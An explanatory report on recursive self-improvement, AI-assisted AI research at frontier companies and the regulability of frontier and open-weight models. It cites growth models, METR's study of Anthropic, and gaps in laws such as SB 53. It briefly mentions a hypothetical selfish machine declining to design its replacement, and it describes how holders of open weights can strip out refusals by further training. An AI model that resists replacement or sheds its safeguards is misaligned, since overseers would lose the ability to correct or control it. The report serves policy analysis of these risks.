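# Recursive self-improvement and the regulation of frontier and open-weight AI models

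## What are recursive self-improvement, open weights and regulability?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Researchers have discussed it since the 1960s. It became a practical concern for governments in the 2020s, when AI companies began using the models they sell for parts of their own programming and research. Some developers also published the weights of capable models in those years. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model and change it. Both developments affect regulability, which is the degree to which a public authority can identify who is responsible for a system, see what the system does, set a standard for it and enforce that standard in time.

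The following sections address three questions. Does self-improvement make the most capable models hard to regulate? Who is accountable when someone improves a downloadable model using its own output? Since downloadable models trail the best ones by some months, how much does that delay matter if progress is slow, or if it is very fast?

### How a developer makes a model

A large language model starts as a network of simple arithmetic units with random weights. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the network and has it repeatedly predict the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, a training program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Pretraining has usually taken the largest share of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Several laws use this number to define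 which models they cover.

A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers next use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The score can come from human raters, another model or an automatic test, such as whether a piece of code runs. At this stage developers teach a model to follow instructions, work through long problems, use tools and refuse certain requests. Practitioners call all training after pretraining "post-training".

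The developer then evaluates the model, sometimes with outside testers, to find out what it can do, whether any of that is dangerous and whether its refusals can be bypassed. After release, the weights of most frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far) stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. Software called a harness gives the model tools, memory and instructions, turning a text predictor into an agent that can carry out a task.

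Many developers also use a model inside the company before they release it, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. This matters for self-improvement because a model can help at every stage of making the next one, by writing the training code, producing practice data, grading attempts and running tests.

### What changes when the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts can withdraw the model the same day. If the public has already downloaded the weights, the company can close its own download page, but people with copies can keep them and pass them on. The developer of a hosted model can also watch for misuse, block an account or add a filter for all users at once. It has no such control over downloaded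 copies, because they run on their holders' machines, offline if necessary, where the developer cannot see how they are used.

Anyone who has the weights can also modify the model. They can train it further on their own data, either to specialise it for a legitimate use or to remove its refusals, and this takes far less compute than the original pretraining. A licence may forbid some changes, but it cannot technically prevent them. Some control remains because the largest models need expensive hardware, which many users rent from companies that can refuse to serve them.

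Different people may do these things after publication, so this report distinguishes four roles. The developer first trains the model, a modifier changes it afterwards, an operator runs it for some purpose, and a host supplies the computers or the download. One company often fills all four roles for a hosted frontier model, but unrelated parties in different countries may fill them for an open-weight model. Statutes define these roles differently, which can greatly affect who is accountable.

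### From Good's argument to present usage

The idea of RSI goes back to Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the abilities of a gifted person, educate it, explain to it how it works, and ask it to design a bigger and cheaper successor. He expected science to advance faster than ever from then on, and guessed that this would begin in 1978. He also saw that a selfish machine might decline to design its own replacement, and proposed letting such a machine enlarge itself instead. He wanted the world to eventually have only one of these machines, under the control of the United Nations, so that several would not come into conflict.

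The version that later writers cite came soon afterwards, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most of them date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. People would need to make no further inventions, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Yudkowsky (2013) reproduces Good's paragraph without it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which attempts to put the argument on an economic footing.

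Good's premises imply that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better, or whether the gain would shrink with every round. They therefore do not justify his "unquestionably". Yudkowsky takes the missing premise from the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls it the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the thesis holds, the process keeps going, but it can level off if each gain leads to a smaller one. Most later disagreement about RSI is about whether the gains shrink.

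Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, introduced a new generation to Good's argument in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and by the 2020s AI companies had taken it up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term RSI for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says that the company has not reached that point. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some companies count any use of AI feedback to improve models as RSI, while others require AI to do all the work itself. In September 2026 the software developer Simon Willison noticed that an OpenAI post about its own research used the initials RSI without spelling them out, and suggested that the term had become the company's new "AGI" (artificial general intelligence)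 (Willison, 2026). Because definitions differ, one company can announce that RSI has begun while a competitor denies it, even if they agree on the facts.

### What improves, and who checks the improvement

Three systems in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, show how widely the things called self-improvement differ.

Self-Refine (2023) has a language model write an answer, criticise it and revise it. The model's weights do not change, and the improvement is lost when the session ends. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that rewrites the code of its own harness. It keeps an archive of modified versions and tests them on programming benchmarks, so useful changes accumulate across versions.

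A-Evolve-Training changed the model's weights. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran the whole post-training of a model with 30 billion weights. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the training runs, read the results and decided what to keep, all without human intervention. The model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth of roughly 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal score was rising while the external score was not, and it began to count a high internal score against a candidate. This is the closest published case to an AI training its successor, but it does not fully qualify because post-training starts from an existing model, and people had chosen the objective and the range of options to search.

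Chen and colleagues sort such systems along two axes, of which the first is what the system improves.

| What the system improves | Typical work | Papers in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | Revising answers, rewriting the harness, collecting reusable skills | 393 |
| Its weights, in a training phase | Learning from data, rewards or opponents that it generates | 340 |
| Its evaluator | Strengthening the judges, tests and rubrics that define "better" | 318 |
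| The research process | Proposing hypotheses, running experiments, discovering algorithms | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The counts are rough because one person sorted the papers with the help of keyword rules.

The second axis is how closed the loop is. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite judges the changes, while people audit the outcome and decide what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its improvements without human review. Assessing danger requires both axes. A model that polishes its own essay unsupervised has closed the loop but poses little danger, whereas the same degree of autonomy over the training of a frontier model would pose much more.

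The survey's main distinction, derived from the two axes, is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended RSI. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external measure, while open-ended RSI also changes the criteria or machinery by which the system improves, so no fixed measure remains. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, explained in lay terms that if each new AI may also refine the definition of "better", descendants a few generations later could differ greatly from their ancestors. Nearly all the papers in the survey study the bounded kind, with a human on the loop. They are weak evidence about the most advanced practice, however, because outsiders know only what the frontier companies publish about their internal work.

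### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, proposed a simpler division in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, ironworkers used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the material for further railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball knows of no historical case, and even people do not qualify, since no generation designs the brains of its children.

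The difference between the two is who sets the goals. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Ball asked who had specified the tasks, and thought it was probably human researchers, which would make this weak recursion. He wants laws to keep people in actual control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI as an input to better AI because it would also prevent benefits in medicine and safety research. His employer has an obvious stake in that conclusion, so his argument should be checked, though not dismissed for that reason.

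The distinction is useful, but weak recursion is not necessarily slow. In one of the futures that Anthropic describes, AI development is substantially automated while people still choose the research directions and judge the results. This is weak recursion by Ball's definition, and he grants that it could raise capabilities faster than anything so far. The boundary is also hard to see from outside, because a manager who approves plans drawn up by an AI may be in charge or may be approving them as a formality, and the organisation chart looks the same in both cases.

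### Regulability

The term "regulability" comes from internet law. Lessig (2006), in *Code version 2.0*, defined it as "the capacity of a government to regulate behavior within its proper reach". To regulate well, he wrote, a government needs to know who someone is, where they are and what they are doing. The early internet gave no simple way to learn any of these things. Lessig gives the example of an invented state called Boral, whose attorney general could control commercial gambling until the servers moved abroad. He concluded that a technology's regulability can change, because people can redesign its architecture to make it easier or harder to govern.

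For AI, it helps to split regulability into four conditions. This report introduces the split as a working tool for the sections that follow. It has no legal standing and does not come from Lessig's work.

Regulation requires a responsible party, a person or company that an authority can name and reach. The authority needs visibility, the ability to find out what the system does and how its makers are changing it. It also needs a usable standard, precise enough for an inspector to tell whether a developer has met it. Finally, it needs timely enforcement, so that an order takes effect before the harm is done or the system has changed into something else. Lessig's three facts fall mostly under the first two conditions. The last two get more weight here because Boral already knew what it wanted to forbid, and illegal casinos do not change fundamentally every few months.

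Lessig (1999) also argued, in *The Limits in Open Code*, that the more of the internet's application software is open source, the less a government can regulate through it. The French government had asked the browser maker Netscape to alter an encryption standard so that officials could read protected traffic. Netscape reportedly replied that it could do very little. The browser's source code was public, so users who disliked a French version could replace the altered part.

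Published weights resemble open code in that anyone who holds them can remove a safeguard, in this case by further training. But programmers can read source code to see what controls it contains, while nobody can yet fully determine a model's behaviour from its weights. Open weights therefore weaken the regulator's control in the way Lessig described, but with less transparency than open code provides.

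### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI that matches human researchers to AI that far surpasses them. A slow takeoff lasts several years, and a fast one lasts months or less. Some authors instead use "slow" for any continuous rise in capability, however short. Here, "slow" and "fast" refer only to calendar time.

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to explain what the speed of self-improvement depends on, though he warned that he was not arguing by analogy. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron brings about. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially. The Chicago reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge with a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had reached the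 same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling at that *k* takes about 1,150 generations in either case, but the generations are much shorter when the reaction doesn't depend on delayed neutrons.

Applied to AI, *k* is the return on using intelligence to make more intelligence. If the return is too low, the process fizzles out, as when performance grows only with the logarithm of effort and each round of reinvestment adds less than the one before. With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and growth accelerates continuously. Yudkowsky cites a prediction by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy would then double in somewhere between a month and a year, so even a continuous takeoff could be fast. With *k* well above 1, there is an explosion, or "hard takeoff", in which a system improves its own software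 or obtains more hardware without waiting for new chip factories. The length of a round matters as much here as it did in Chicago. A loop that must wait for a long training run or a new data centre turns more slowly than one that only has to edit code, even if both gain the same amount each time.

Takeoff speed also determines how large a capability gap a given time lag produces. An open-weight model's time lag is how long after frontier models it reaches the same capability, and its capability gap is how far below them it is at a given moment. When the best models change little in half a year, a model six months behind is nearly as capable as they are. In a fast takeoff, the same lag could separate a competent research assistant from a system that no human researcher can match.

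## How much AI research do AI systems do, and could the loop sustain itself?

The speed of a takeoff depends on how much AI contributes to AI research and on whether that contribution grows with each round. For a long time, outsiders could estimate the size of the contribution only from what AI companies chose to publish. On 5 November 2026, METR released a study of Anthropic that drew on the company's internal data. It is now the best starting point, although the public cannot check much of it.

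### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by Zvi that quotes the study at length, the data they could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents and internal documents about research that agents had done by themselves. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and, in a few cases, withheld relevant information.

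To measure the pace of progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, scores rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

METR's overall judgement differs slightly from this measurement. It believes Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range is a better guide than the confidence interval, which covers the scatter in the scores but not the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing.

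The result also depends on models that nobody outside the company can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic's technical card for its Haiku 5.5 model had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its own figure was higher because it included the newer, unreleased models. Zvi concedes that, with the public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and that the pace did not change lastingly.

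METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). The real factor is probably somewhat higher, since its researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

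Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people rather than by working fully autonomously, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the finding by saying that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is what Dean Ball calls weak recursion, and it had already roughly doubled the pace of research.

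### How far the figure can be trusted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted and indicate which findings depended on that material. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the data.

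McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious if the study is right, but it also means that companies have the most reason to keep secret the most important evidence about self-improvement. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that the company had already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

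METR is somewhat independent of the companies it studies. Donations fund it and it takes no payment for its evaluations, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. In this case it also relied on two Anthropic researchers, who collected and analysed data and gave feedback throughout. These ties do not suggest that METR was lenient. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and it has twice criticised Anthropic's own accounts of the subject.

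In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risks of automated research and found that the argument did not adequately support the company's conclusion. METR said that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the coarseness of the answers. It also said the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR later reviewed Anthropic's August report, publishing this second review on the same day as the main study. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates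 the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The August statement and the November figure are closer than they look. Anthropic compared its research with what it would achieve without AI, while METR compared the present with the past. The factor of 1.7 worked out above is also "not yet twice as fast". The dispute is about whether the public report gave readers a fair impression of the trend.

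The index may mislead in either direction. It measures tasks whose results are easy to verify, and reinforcement learning improves performance on these most readily, so progress on vaguer work could be slower. METR also warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later rate look fast. But the figure could prove too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again.

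Test scores can greatly overstate how much useful work AI systems do. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, AI agents fix bugs in real software projects, and automatic tests check the fixes. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed. If that proportion stays constant as scores rise, the trend in scores is still informative, but it becomes misleading if training improves the scores faster than the work.

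Capabilities can also accelerate without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested which best predicted data not used to fit them. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because people had developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and so includes much of that change, but another such advance after October 2025 would look just like self-improvement on a chart of scores. Telling the two apart requires knowing what Anthropic's researchers did differently, and the company redacted that information.

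The choice of index also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's version of the index differs from Epoch's. His best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding skill matters more for starting a feedback loop. This is a fair argument, but it implies that Anthropic's index may overstate progress in other areas.

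### What staff reports and code counts add

Anthropic's employees give far higher figures than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because a gain in one person's output does not produce an equal gain for the company.

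Such polls had drawn complaints before. When Anthropic reported that an earlier Mythos model made its employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the exact question was and how long people had spent on it. It suggested that Anthropic either explain its own view of the speed-up or leave such surveys out of its technical documents.

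Even in careful surveys, people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial with experienced open-source developers, METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed them down. Its newer data suggest that later models do speed developers up, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the trial no longer works well. Some developers declined to take part and others kept some of their work out of the study, perhaps because the tools had become too useful to go without. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the raw data showed.

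METR (2026) then surveyed technical workers, who reported a median change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on how METR asked, and of 3 times in their speed. Speed rose more than value because people did some tasks faster that were not worth much, or that they would not otherwise have done. METR's own staff reported the smallest change in value of any group in the survey. METR suspected that they remembered its past findings on the gap between perceived and actual gains.

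Counting lines of code avoids relying on people's opinions, but it can overstate productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each engineer produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before, and said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, tried to estimate from this figure how much a researcher's total output had grown. He assumed that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025, and no wordier, and applied several standard economic models. Under all of them, coding agents alone would have more than doubled output. Others at METR disagree with him. His result depends mostly on the assumption about quality, and AI agents can produce a lot of code that a person would have written more briefly.

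*My picture of the present in AI*, an outsider's essay written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated a lower speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, of about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times a few months later.

| Source | What it measures | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of November 2026 | Growth of Anthropic's capability index, against the period before October 2025 | 1.9 times | Easily verified tasks; most evidence redacted |
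| Anthropic staff, in The Indian Express | Own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times | Informal polls |
| Anthropic | Lines of code per engineer per day | 8 times | Counts quantity only |
| Kwa | A researcher's total output | More than 2 times | Assumes that the quality of code is unchanged |
| *My picture of the present in AI* | Speed of research engineering, early 2026 | 1.6 times | An outsider's estimate |
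| METR | Value of technical workers' output | 1.4 to 2 times | Self-reports |

The estimated speedup from AI is smaller for a whole organisation than for single tasks, because code is only one input to research. Someone must still choose the question, wait for the experiment to run and decide what the result means, and these steps take up a larger share of the time once coding is fast. The organisation-wide speedup is what matters for regulation. Most serious estimates for 2026 put it between 1.5 and 2 times, with considerable uncertainty in both directions.

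### Research that AI systems lead

Another way to measure automation is by how much of the work AI leads. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, and humans still supervised the work. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the figure in a list of actions he considers in tension with Anthropic's stated caution. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list.

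The share of research steps that AI leads is only a rough guide to how much it speeds up research. Suppose a project consists of 100 equal steps done one after another, and AI completes 26 of them instantly while the others take as long as before. The project then takes 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. If AI completed 90 steps instantly, the project would be 10 times as fast, and with 99 steps it would be 100 times as fast. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the last few steps, so a company could go from modest to very large speed-ups within a short time if its AI systems learned to do those as well. The example understates the speed-up in one respect, because AI also helps people with the 74 steps it does not lead.

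In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. It next aims to build a full AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress" towards this, The Indian Express reports. Both companies chose their own definitions and assessed their own results, so OpenAI's intern milestone cannot be compared with Anthropic's 26% figure.

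*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) provided an independent test by giving AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and letting them do the work. The agents managed all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and authors may judge a machine's competing work harshly. Still, the result fits the rest of the evidence. AI systems do well when somebody has already specified what success would look like, and METR's factor of two applies to that kind of task. Ball's objection to the study, that people had probably specified the tasks, therefore affects what the finding means rather than whether it is correct.

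How much this limit matters depends on how much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks. A large part does. Making a training run use its chips more efficiently, testing a hundred variants of a training recipe and cleaning a data set all have clear measures of success. People have to judge which measures are worth improving, and no one has published a figure for how much AI speeds up that part.

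### When does growth feed on itself?

A company's progress can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. In a July 2026 METR note introducing a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham separate the question of how AI may accelerate AI research from the question of whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain the acceleration. A simple equation from the economics of innovation helps answer the second question.

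Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Let *R* be research effort, from people and machines together. The growth rate of *A* is then

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) expresses how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth, and if it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because two teams try the same idea. The exponent β (beta) expresses how much harder research becomes as the easy ideas run out. If β is 1, the same effort produces only half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.

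So far there is no feedback. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research and that research effort rises in proportion to *A*, because more efficient algorithms allow the same computers to run more or better AI researchers. Replacing *R* with *A* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If β exceeds λ, efficiency still rises, but its growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

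With β at 1 and λ at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 0.87 times as long as the one before (2^(−0.2)). With λ at 0.8, it takes 1.15 times as long (2^(0.2)). This small difference compounds with each doubling. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| λ (with β = 1) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 21 months | About 10 years |
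| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | Just under 3 years |

Ten doublings make algorithms about a thousand times as efficient. In the third case, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 46 months, which is impossible. Long before then, some limit on what algorithms can achieve with a given computer would make β larger. The equation can indicate whether a loop speeds up at the start, but not how far it goes.

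Whether growth speeds up depends only on which exponent is larger, so λ does not have to be above 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, growth still accelerates, though more gently. Researchers therefore often quote the ratio λ/β, which is the number of extra doublings of efficiency that one doubling of research effort eventually produces. This ratio plays the same role as *k* in Yudkowsky's account of the nuclear reactor, and its break-even point is also 1.

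METR's finding cannot show whether the ratio is above or below 1. When a company first gives its researchers a powerful assistant, research effort rises and growth jumps, whatever the value of β. If AI use then stopped spreading and the models stopped getting better at research, the boost would wear off. With both exponents at 1 and no other source of growth, a one-time doubling of effort would double the growth rate, which would return to its original level once efficiency had doubled. A measurement taken soon after the jump would show the same factor of two whether the loop was about to run away or slow down.

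METR's measure also differs from *A*, because capability depends on compute as well as on algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing compute and that this half has continued at its old pace. To make total progress 1.9 times as fast, the algorithmic half must have become 2.8 times as fast, which would make the loop look stronger. But if the staff polls can be believed, and a 12-fold rise in researchers' productivity produced only a 2.8-fold rise in algorithmic progress, the implied λ would be about 0.4, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. High self-reports are therefore not evidence for an explosive loop. Combined with METR's figure, they would suggest that something other than researchers' productivity is holding progress back.

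### What the estimates rest on

The best-known estimate of the ratio comes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compared how quickly algorithms had improved with how quickly the research effort behind them had grown. The ratio was above 1 if efficiency doubled more often than cumulative research effort. They concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns, so progress might keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips.

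The calculation rests on two extrapolations. The historical data come from human researchers, whose numbers and computing budgets grew together, so it is hard to know which produced the improvements. The calculation also assumes that doubling AI labour helps as much as doubling human labour did, although a thousand copies of one model may share blind spots and repeat each other's mistakes.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is to sustain itself. If strength means the ratio λ/β, his claim implies a present value of 0.1 to 0.2. Each doubling would then take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the one before (again with β at 1), and self-improvement alone would soon fade. This need not contradict Forethought's conclusion, because Eth and Davidson ask what happens once AI does all the research. Today AI mostly assists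 people, and an increase in *A* raises total research effort by much less than the same proportion. The disagreement is over how far the loop will strengthen as the remaining human steps disappear.

The loop could strengthen a great deal if thinking limits research, but very little if experiments do. Most ideas in AI have to be tried out, and each trial uses chips for hours or weeks. Suppose that research effort combines AI labour and compute for experiments, with a weight of 0.6 on labour and 0.4 on compute, and that the stock of chips is fixed. Doubling the labour then raises *R* only by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. A λ of 1.2 falls to an effective 0.72, so the loop slows instead of accelerating, and each doubling takes 1.21 times as long as the last. In this example, labour would need a weight of more than 0.83 to keep the effective λ above 1.

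Even this formula may be too optimistic, because it assumes that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If experiments cannot be replaced, faster thinking only shortens the time between them, so a team that spends half its time waiting for results can at most double its pace.

One good reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Another is that abler researchers can choose more informative experiments, or learn from small models what they would otherwise test on large ones. Eth and Davidson relied on workarounds of this kind. But some findings from small models do not hold for large ones. If useful experiments must stay close to the size of the newest models, they will need more compute as those models grow, which will use up much of what better algorithms save.

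METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no evidence of significant ones for the next 12 months in algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it favours continued acceleration. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis. The finding applies to a company that keeps buying more chips, and Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion worth of compute. Compute is therefore not expected to stop progress while the supply is growing, but the finding does not establish that software could improve itself on a fixed supply.

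In the near future, a company may be able to progress very quickly without a self-sustaining loop, as long as investors pay for more chips and AI takes over more of the research. If the ratio is below 1, the pace will depend on outside supplies of money, electricity and chips, and it will slow when any of these runs short. Such shortages would matter much less if the ratio were above 1.

The three unreleased models in METR's study finished training within about four months of each other at most. If each helped build the next, a round currently takes roughly a month or two. But the training runs may have overlapped, in which case the earlier models could have contributed little to the later ones.

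Forecasts of full automation differ accordingly. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. After METR's study, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures in a comment that Zvi quotes, and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Todd's method assumes that the last and least well-specified tasks will be automated as quickly as the first ones were. Kirgis and colleagues' two rejected papers are a reason to doubt that, but agents may improve considerably before the end of 2027.

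## Why would self-improvement make frontier models harder to regulate?

The main laws on frontier models date from 2024 to 2026, when people still led most AI research. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier developers, in September 2025. New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Some of its duties, including a yearly audit, start only in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026).

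These laws fit the way companies made models in the early 2020s. Their drafters assumed that a model is a finished object, that danger begins when a company releases it, that training compute tracks capability, that testers can keep up with developers, and that people can see and explain what a system has done. Self-improvement weakens all five assumptions, but some of the resulting gaps in the law would be much easier to close than others.

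### A model is a finished object

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it first releases a frontier model, and again when it releases a "substantially modified version". Large developers must include a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks. These rules work well when a company trains a model for some months, stops, tests the result and sells it under a version number.

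Self-improvement makes such stopping points less distinct. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said its researchers had used the model to debug its own training run and had used early versions to improve the training of later ones (quoted in Dean Ball, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Hyperdimensional). Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, expect models that stay inside a company to change even more fluidly. No outside customers need a stable version of these models, so the company can keep training them on its own data and connecting them to other internal systems. A risk assessment written in March may therefore be out of date by May, even if the company has not announced a new model.

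Developers largely decide which changes to a model trigger regulatory requirements. Under SB 53, each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it determines whether a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. In the EU, a provider must reassess a high-risk model when its capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper point out that the provider judges which changes are material.

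Which earlier version a model is compared with can matter more than the threshold for reassessing it. Suppose a model's score on a dangerous task rises by 2% a week, and the company reassesses the model only after a rise of 10%. If the company compares each version with the previous week's, it never reassesses, even though the score is 2.8 times as high after a year. It would have to reassess in the fifth week if it compared each version with the last one it assessed.

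Some improvements also happen outside the weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine became better at programming by rewriting its own harness, without using training compute. SB 53 defines a frontier model by training compute, and its text does not make clear whether a model with a much better harness is a "substantially modified version".

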